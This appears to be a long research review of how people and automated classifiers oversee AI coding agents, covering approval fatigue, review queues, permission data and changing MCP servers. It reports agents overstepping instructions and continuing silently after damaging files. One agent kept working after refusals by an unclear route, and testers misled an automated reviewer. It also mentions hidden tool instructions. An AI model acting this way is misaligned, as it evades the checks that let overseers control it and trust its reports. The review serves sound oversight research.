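If people judge individual prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, in which the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

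One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The agent then followed those rules, and actions outside the categories ran automatically.

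| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time, although a longer trial might have spread the time spent writing them over more actions. The agent completed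 most of the required actions in all three groups.

The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide during the simulated day. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without any loss, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. When questioned before the simulated day, participants had said the agent should never take 56 of the overreach actions, but they later approved 24 of those. They reported feeling in control whichever system they used.

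Yan can't say why this group approved so many of the actions it was asked about. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went mainly to more permissive people. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so recruitment wasn't fully random. But among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap with approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

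The middle group shows how much a check's effect depends on what happens after it flags an action. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the required ones, but participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the system had blocked everything it flagged, no overreach would have gone ahead, but three required actions out of 11 would also have been blocked. Anthropic's 89% counts commands that the classifier blocked outright. However, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a persistent agent can return the decision to a person.

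Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they saw every action, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare these rates directly. Yan described each action in plain language, and some overreach was mild enough that participants may have welcomed it. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Bad actions were also much more common in Yan's experiment, where 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts.

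### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and rated the severity of computer-security warnings. They saw each warning four times a day, among pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker recorded how many separate points they looked at, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also fell with repetition. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found a large drop in the brain's response the second time people saw a warning.

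The second experiment by Vance and colleagues more closely resembles admitting a component. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each weekday, they chose three of ten apps to try. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these four.

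The students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at first, but only 64% by the end. The researchers had randomly assigned some students to see a warning that looked different every time, for example with a new colour or animation. These students still rejected 76% at the end, compared with 55% for those whose warning always looked the same.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of these involved a dangerous permission. Asking people less often may therefore not be enough to keep them careful. Some of the decline may have come from learning rather than inattention, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so the 21-point difference between them probably came from the warnings' changing appearance.

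Vance and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that resembles Anthropic's swap. After people had rapidly dismissed the same dialog many times, its message changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. These results support the idea that Anthropic's testers became less attentive, even if comparing early and late prompts exaggerates the change.

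Reviewers pay less attention as prompts accumulate, so a security system can do harm by asking for approval too often. Turan, in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), argues that sending every agent action to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than sending only some. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose that one of 100 commands is dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 100 has about an 11% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a filter passes on only the ten commands it rates riskiest, and these include the dangerous one 89% of the time, the chance rises to about 15%. If the filter blocked those ten commands instead, it would stop the dangerous one 89% of the time.

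Choosing which actions to send for approval is partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions, they agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52).

### Targets too rare to notice

Even a reviewer who isn't tired may miss something because it rarely appears. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists many later experiments with similar results. People who almost never find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

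Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

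In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Malicious components may be about as rare as the items that players usually missed.

Automated scanning could help reviewers by making attacks less rare among the components they see. In the earlier example of 1,000 newcomers, 1% of all the components were malicious, compared with about 8% of those that scanning flagged. Even 8% is low, since *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) used a rate of 10% for the rare condition in its experiment with 60 people.

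Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while Wolfe's participants missed 30% of rare targets, so rarity alone can't account for Anthropic's result. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers had a coding task to finish and no particular reason to expect an attack. Recognizing a dangerous command also requires more knowledge than spotting a hammer.

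*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and examines whether extra planted targets can reduce it. A company could similarly add an occasional false change of bank details to the clerk's queue, then tell the clerk whether they caught it. Even if this didn't improve the clerk's attention, it would let the company estimate how many real attacks the clerk would miss. A short delay before each approved change takes effect might also help. In some search experiments, people had answered too fast, and they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

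### Warnings that people do heed

People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users in May and June 2013. Firefox users continued past only 7.2% of warnings about malware and 9.1% of those about phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Chrome users continued past 23.2% and 18.0%, respectively.

Warnings about a site's security certificate, which a browser shows when it can't confirm who runs the site, had less effect. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of them and Chrome users past 70.2%. Many of these warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured sites, so some users were right to continue. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit, which raised Chrome's rate and may have worn its users down.

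Akhawe and Felt did find signs of fatigue. Chrome users continued past the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time and past expired certificates, a rarer error, 57.4% of the time. They also dismissed the common error faster. Technical skill didn't guarantee caution, since users of Chrome's experimental daily version continued past 54.8% of malware warnings. Extra clicks didn't seem to deter anyone who had already decided to continue. Wording and layout can matter more. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

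The malware warnings had advantages that permission prompts usually lack. They appeared only when the browser found the site on a list of dangerous ones, and that list was almost always right. They also filled the whole page, and users could usually leave without losing much. A typical permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, and refusing it holds up the work.

A company could make its clerk's prompts more like the malware warnings. Its payment software could accept routine notes from the invoice server automatically, and stop to show a full-page warning only when the server tries to replace a supplier's account number. The warning could show the old and new numbers, with an instruction to telephone the supplier. A clerk who sees two of these warnings a month is much more likely to take them seriously than one who confirms 40 changes every afternoon.

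Familiarity may still weaken such a warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited, but responded less predictably to warnings about sites they knew. If people treat components the same way, they will be more careful with a new component than with an established one that has just become malicious.

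### Choosing a component

Nearly all of these experiments test approval of single actions or warnings. Admitting a component is a rarer and larger decision. As Li and colleagues showed for skills, one approval can cover everything the component later leads the agent to do. The reviewer may have more time, colleagues to consult and a scanner's report to read, which could make the review better than you would expect from Anthropic's figures. Claude Code users do reject proposed plans far more often than single commands. But the reviewer also has to judge behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

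One experiment, in *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025), tests admission directly. Twenty people used a simulated catalogue of 12 MCP servers, four of them malicious. They first chose servers without any warning about attacks, then tried to identify the malicious ones, and finally analysed how the attacks worked. They consistently struggled to recognise the malicious servers and often installed them unknowingly. In interviews, they said they were worried about the security of MCP servers but had become desensitised to security alerts.

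The experiment was small, and the participants had no real data at stake. But a third of the servers were malicious, which should have made the task easier than it is in a public registry. Part of the difficulty was a lack of information. Song and colleagues explain that a user may see a simplified description of a tool while the model reads the full text, including any hidden instructions. In a rug pull, the tool contains nothing malicious when the user approves it. In both cases, more careful reading would help only if the reviewer could see the full definitions and any later changes to them.

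More effort doesn't always produce better judgements, even when the evidence is available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and looked through its output, but skipped the one check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

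It is also unclear whether a classifier would keep its advantage over people in decisions about components. Willison gives the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running its tests. The fetch command looks routine, but it downloads and runs a second malicious package. A person or model who sees only the command has little information to judge it by.

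A better test of admission would have reviewers vet real new components for their own projects, with a rare malicious one inserted at random, and record how often they reject harmless components as well as how often they catch malicious ones. It could then compare one thorough review at the start with several shorter reviews as each component gained wider access. Staged access gives later reviewers logs of what the component did, but it also requires more decisions, which can tire reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

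## Review queues, approval records and surveys of developers

More approval decisions also take more of reviewers' time, and delays grow out of all proportion once reviewers are almost fully occupied. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn. The average time from arrival to clearance is then

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The table applies this to a reviewer who can clear 10 cases a day.

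| New cases a day | Average time to clearance | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

With 8 new cases a day, the reviewer is free for a fifth of the time, which keeps the queue short. If a manager raises the load to 9.9 cases a day, almost none of that free time is left, and the average wait becomes twenty times as long, about 10 days. In the model, some reviews take much longer than others. If they all took equally long, the average wait at that load would be about 5 days, which is still long enough to tempt people to install a tool without approval.

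Re-reviews of changed components take up the same reviewer's hours as newcomers. If the company has approved 500 components and 12% of them change in a month, checking each change adds 60 cases, or 3 per working day. With 6.5 newcomers a day, the average case takes less than a third of a day without re-reviews and 2 days with them. With 8 newcomers a day, the total of 11 exceeds the reviewer's capacity of 10, and the backlog grows by one case a day.

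Every approval also adds a component that may change later. If 12% change each month, re-reviewing the changed ones would take all of one reviewer's time once there are about 1,670 approved components. A company that never removes components will eventually reach this limit, even if it adds them slowly.

### The plugin queue at WordPress

WordPress, a program for running websites, has a public directory of more than 78,000 plugins and themes. People review each new plugin before it enters. The directory has much the same admission problem as a registry of agent components, and its reviewers publish their figures.

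According to *Update on the status of the team* (2026), about 301 plugins were waiting for review at the start of February 2026, 580 at the end of that month and roughly 1,050 by mid-April. Developers submitted around 500 plugins a week in March and the queue was growing by about 70 a week, so the reviewers were keeping up with all but about one in seven submissions.

Three new reviewers joined in early April, and the team cleared the backlog within weeks. In May it completed nearly 3,000 first reviews, compared with about 1,100 a year earlier. Automated tools also contributed to the increase. *The WordPress Ecosystem is Growing* (2025) credits an automatic check, in place since September 2024, with a 41% reduction in issues at approval. Recruiting is also slow compared with the queue's growth. Training a reviewer takes about two months, and the queue had more than tripled in two and a half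 months.

Under this system, people checked only the first version of a plugin. *Protect The Shire* (2026) explains that WordPress distributed every later release as soon as the developer published it. The paper counts over 3,000 commits (saved changes to plugin code) in a single day, about as many as the team's first reviews in its record month. Several commits can belong to one release, but even if only one in ten needed a review, people would have to do about 9,000 reviews a month at that rate, three times the record.

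### What Claude Code users approve

Coding agents request approval far more often than registries do. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 2% of requests are unwanted, a reviewer who stops every unwanted one still approves 98% of all requests, and one who never reads them approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and denied 90.3% of invented requests in which the agent overstepped its instructions. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to plant bad requests, as in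 the study of 1,053 testers, or measure how closely people look at each request.

The 39% figure is also hard to interpret. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan usually gives them enough detail to form an opinion. The figure shows that users do refuse when a question seems worth answering, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts, so the share of refusals has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may now ask for fewer things they don't want. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, so their approval records alone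 could make them look less careful than they are.

The ways users avoid prompts are clearer evidence of the burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and 43% had one allowing any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with allow-rules, but even in the second case nearly a quarter of all users had a rule this broad. In addition, 62% had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

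Broad rules can also cover components installed later. If a clerk lets an agent run any Python program and somebody then installs a skill containing a Python script, the script can run without an approval prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found rules for Python among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users. One settings file contained a standing permission to launch Codex with its safeguards off.

### Reviewers of agents' code

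Approval records are more informative when they follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. The 11,429 reviews covered seven months of 2025 and came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
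|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

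Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the agents may have written better code. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. The median size of pull requests stayed flat, so later ones weren't just shorter. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The researchers also fitted a model for each reviewer that included experience and the calendar date, and experience predicted approval better.

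None of these checks rules out the possibility that the agents' code got better. If the agents improved over seven months and human programmers didn't, approval rates would rise only for agents. Size is a poor measure of quality. Experience and date are also hard to separate in the model, because a person's twentieth review always comes later than their tenth, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and their users may have learned which tasks to give them.

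Yu and colleagues consider the fall in comments their best evidence for habituation. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. The argument seems unconvincing, since better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and someone with good reason to trust a supplier would sensibly spend less time checking its work.

The longer wait includes all the time before a reviewer started on the request, so it is consistent with a growing backlog and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. In the queue model, a wait 3.5 times as long could result from spare capacity falling from 3.5 reviews a day to one. An overloaded reviewer might also approve more requests to get through the queue, without having grown used to them.

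The increase is also clear only for GitHub Copilot, where approval rose by 9.1 points among people reviewing its work. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the 95% intervals include no change. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests, warns that patterns in the data may reflect where people used each agent rather than what the agent could do.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) notes that two earlier quality studies of these data did not track changes over time. It would help to compare how often projects had to repair or undo code that a reviewer approved early on and code that the same reviewer approved later. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence that people approve more and comment less as they gain experience, but weak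 evidence that they miss more faults.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can show whether people think they have become less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

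Some of this is selective rather than careless, because 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But several interviewees described approvals that could hardly have involved any judgement. One said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and ship the code if it worked in a test.

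After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or another way to do what they had just refused. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, self-declared bots and answers that came in too quickly, among others. The survey asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for internet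 access and connected tools (36%), which outside components often need.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two tasks require different information. For example, the finished code won't show that an agent read a password file along the way. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were more careful with several kinds of action, possibly because they had something concrete to check.

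Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. A company may therefore need to do more than warn its clerks about rug pulls.

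Supervision also takes effort that a count of prompts does not measure. Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reading code they had not written ranked highest. Most (69%) also agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. This is a serious problem for probation, because every staged design needs a record of a component's behaviour to promote the component or trace damage after a fault. Developers seem to want such records, since 57.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents asked for lasting information or audit logs.

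Both surveys relied on volunteers and on what they remembered or were willing to admit. The reported rates of careless approval are probably too low, and the 47.7% figure for self-reported careful reading may be too high. Respondents in both surveys may also differ from finance clerks, who may be less able to judge a shell command but more likely to notice a wrong account number.

### 290 reports of agents damaging files

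In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most are complaints on GitHub. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed all actions to run without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, one prompt for permission to run a setup script did not show the code inside it. A few reports had both problems.

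Besides review, contributing causes included the model's own mistakes (168 reports) and failures in the surrounding software (218). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a company can't rely on the agent to report the problem.

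The reports show that prompts fail in two separate ways, so fixing one won't fix the other. They can't be used to measure how risky it is to turn prompts off. Users had done so in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off, but the reports cover many products, people are more likely to publish dramatic failures, and nobody files a report when a prompt prevents harm.

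### Ways to ration human review

A company can shorten the queue without eliminating most reviews. If an automatic check settled a fifth of the 9.9 cases a reviewer receives each day, the average wait would fall from ten days to half a day. It is harder to determine which decisions people can safely give up.

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI that allows a rough comparison. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Each approval took about 8 seconds in Yan's experiment. At that rate, 720 approvals would take around an hour and a half, not counting the time people need to return to their work. The table shows how many decisions a person would still have to make under different arrangements.

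| Arrangement | Decisions for a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every request | 720 | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
| Approve only what a cautious filter flags | About 60, if it wrongly flags 8.5% | The filter may pass something harmful |
| Check a random 5% afterwards | 36 | The harm may already be permanent |
| Automated review, with people for the remainder | 3 | The automated reviewer may be wrong or deceived |
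| Approve the result of a whole task | One per task | Large reviews are hard, and some effects cannot be undone |

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. The user therefore makes fewer, larger decisions. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in 8 and left the other 3 for the user to catch at the end. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions.

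This works only while a change is still reversible. A file system can't recall a sent email or make an agent forget a password, so YoloFS asks the user for permission immediately before the agent reads sensitive files. Larger decisions may also be harder, since 55% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes. The finance company could collect the invoice server's changes to bank details and have a clerk check them together before the day's payments go out. But if the server made 40 changes a day, the clerk could easily miss a wrong entry in the list.

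Some agent tools match the level of review to the risk of the action. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check, and sends riskier actions to a classifier. OpenAI similarly lets developers move quickly on low-risk actions and makes higher-risk ones explicit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys such designs. The best published result in the survey is from a system that asked only about risky actions and stopped every targeted attack while losing 2% of its usefulness.

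Human reviewers can be more effective when they are sent fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates this with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer saw all 125 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When a filter sent on only the riskiest 64% of requests, this fell to 42%, which is still very poor. The improvement depends on assumptions about fatigue that nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

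Sorting by risk requires reliable labels. Yan built a program that uses a language model to assign tools to categories, such as spending and deleting, from each tool's definition. In a test where the user had banned a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Yan tested only honest descriptions, and a malicious supplier would write the definition to look harmless.

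*Sampling after the fact.* If a person checks a random share s of a component's actions, the chance of seeing at least one of k bad ones is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With a 5% sample, the company has a 64% chance of catching a server that returns 20 wrong invoices, but only a 5% chance of catching one that changes a single account number. Sampling is therefore a low-effort way to detect a component that keeps making the same mistake, but a poor defence against one well-planned theft. The company could check every action of a dangerous kind and sample the rest. Either way, it needs logs, which four out of five developers in Wu and colleagues' survey don't report keeping.

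In OpenAI's snapshot, an automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer route, and only 3 requests reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. They warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

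Anthropic's classifier checks an agent's actions in two stages. In early results, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. Together they blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by mistake but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. According to Anthropic, a later round of outside testing and improvement reduced misses on a set of invented attacks from 12% to 7%.

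In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example by taking a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. Users know what they meant better than a classifier can infer it, so the few remaining interruptions may be best used to ask about intent. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and advises manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

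Review practices will last only if false alarms stay rare. OpenAI accepted a slightly lower catch rate from its automated code reviewer to reduce false alarms, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy tools. A company can also avoid some reviews by withholding access, as with the invoice server's read-only credential. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort in this area into such limits.

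Since June 2026, WordPress has used several AI models and a malware scanner to review every plugin release, including the updates its volunteers could never have read. Releases with a high risk score don't reach users. *Automated Security Review* says developers can appeal to a person, but that publishing a corrected version is almost always faster. An honest developer whose release triggers a false alarm may therefore have to rewrite sound code or wait for a human review, while users stay on the old version.

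## How often components change after approval, and what catches it

WordPress can scan every plugin update because it distributes the updates itself. Agent components often come straight from their suppliers, and the operator of a remote server can change the server without publishing an update. If the company approved the invoice-lookup server in March, it needs to know how likely the server is to have changed by June, and how it would find out.

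The operator can rewrite a tool's description or its code or, as Shen and colleagues point out, reroute the connection to another machine. Someone else can slip malicious code into software that the server depends on. A series of small changes, none alarming on its own, can also make a tool malicious. Honest suppliers rewrite descriptions, move machines and update code too, so counts of changes mostly measure ordinary maintenance.

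### Registry entries over 89 days

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that time, and 19,099 different servers appeared in at least one copy. Bharti computed a fingerprint of each server's whole entry and another of its description, then checked when each fingerprint changed.

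Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. Across three separate 30-day periods, the share of entries that changed ranged from 11.4% to 12.3%. After 89 days, about 19% of entries and 7% of descriptions had changed, though these figures are based on the fairly small number of servers listed early on.

The daily rate seems to predict far more change than this. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If those changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

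1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358

or 35.8%, three times the measured figure. The prediction fails because the same servers keep changing. Suppose one server in a hundred changes every day and the others never do. The daily rate is 1%, and the formula predicts that 26 servers will have changed after a month, when only one has. The registry is less extreme, but three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed at all, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

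A company needs to know both how many components change and how many changes they produce. At the registry's average, about 60 of 500 approved components would change within a month, but they would produce about 220 separate changes. A reviewer who clears 10 cases a day would need a little over a working month to review every change.

Servers change most often when they are new to the registry. They had 38 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week, compared with 6.9 in their tenth. Part of the gap is because the two figures cover different servers, but the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9 among servers that Bharti could follow throughout. For a component that is new to everyone, first-contact vetting therefore goes out of date fastest during probation, when the company has the least other evidence.

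None of this measures changes to the tools themselves. The registry's description is at most 100 characters long, while the agent's model reads the much longer tool definitions that come from the server. The invoice server could add a hostile instruction to those definitions without changing its registry entry. It could also publish a new version number, which changes the entry, without changing any tool. Bharti acknowledges this limit explicitly. The figure for live tools could be higher or lower than 11.9%.

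### Same name, different host

*Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan's September 2026 census, compares published versions instead of days. It covers 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry and 37,160 steps from one version to the next. Of these servers, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address at least once.

Kraishan counts a change as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Many of these changes were probably less serious than the term suggests. Any rewritten description counts, even if the supplier only corrected a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten descriptions.

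The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. A client that had already installed one could start sending requests to another machine without notifying the user. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can tell a migration from a takeover. The finance company would phone a supplier whose invoices suddenly carried new bank details, and a new host seems to deserve the same caution.

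Changes also come early, with a median time to first change of zero days among servers that changed. This may be largely because suppliers often fix mistakes right after a first release, but an approval of the first version could still have been out of date the same day.

Kraishan also scanned the source code. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding. If 7% of the other servers had such a finding, about 18% of those with silent changes would. Most of the serious findings involved servers that accepted network connections too freely, which suggests carelessness more than malice. Kraishan attributes both the findings and the unannounced changes to poor development practices.

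The scanner's false positives make the link harder to interpret. When Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, only 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.17 for command injection to 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version. Larger projects also had more findings, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for size, so some of the association may come from big projects that release often. Frequent silent changes are a reason to look at a component sooner, but they are weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

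Popularity is even less informative, since a project's GitHub star count was almost uncorrelated with its number of findings. High-severity findings were most common in the second-lowest tenth by popularity (18.6% of servers) and least common in the top tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend between them. After adjustment for code size and age, projects with more stars tended to have fewer findings, but a user can't make that adjustment from the star count alone.

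### Tool definitions from first release to latest

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers and compared the tool definitions in each server's first release with those in its latest. Suppliers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%.

Such changes can reduce an agent's performance even when nobody means harm. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 working servers in ways they had seen real developers do it, and compared how agents did on the same tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Added and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. In one example, a new sentence in the description of a tool that finds train tickets referred the agent to a second tool for station codes.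 The sentence is helpful, but an attacker who wanted the agent to call a second tool would write a very similar one.

The table sets out what each study counted, along with a smaller study of tools' answers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*.

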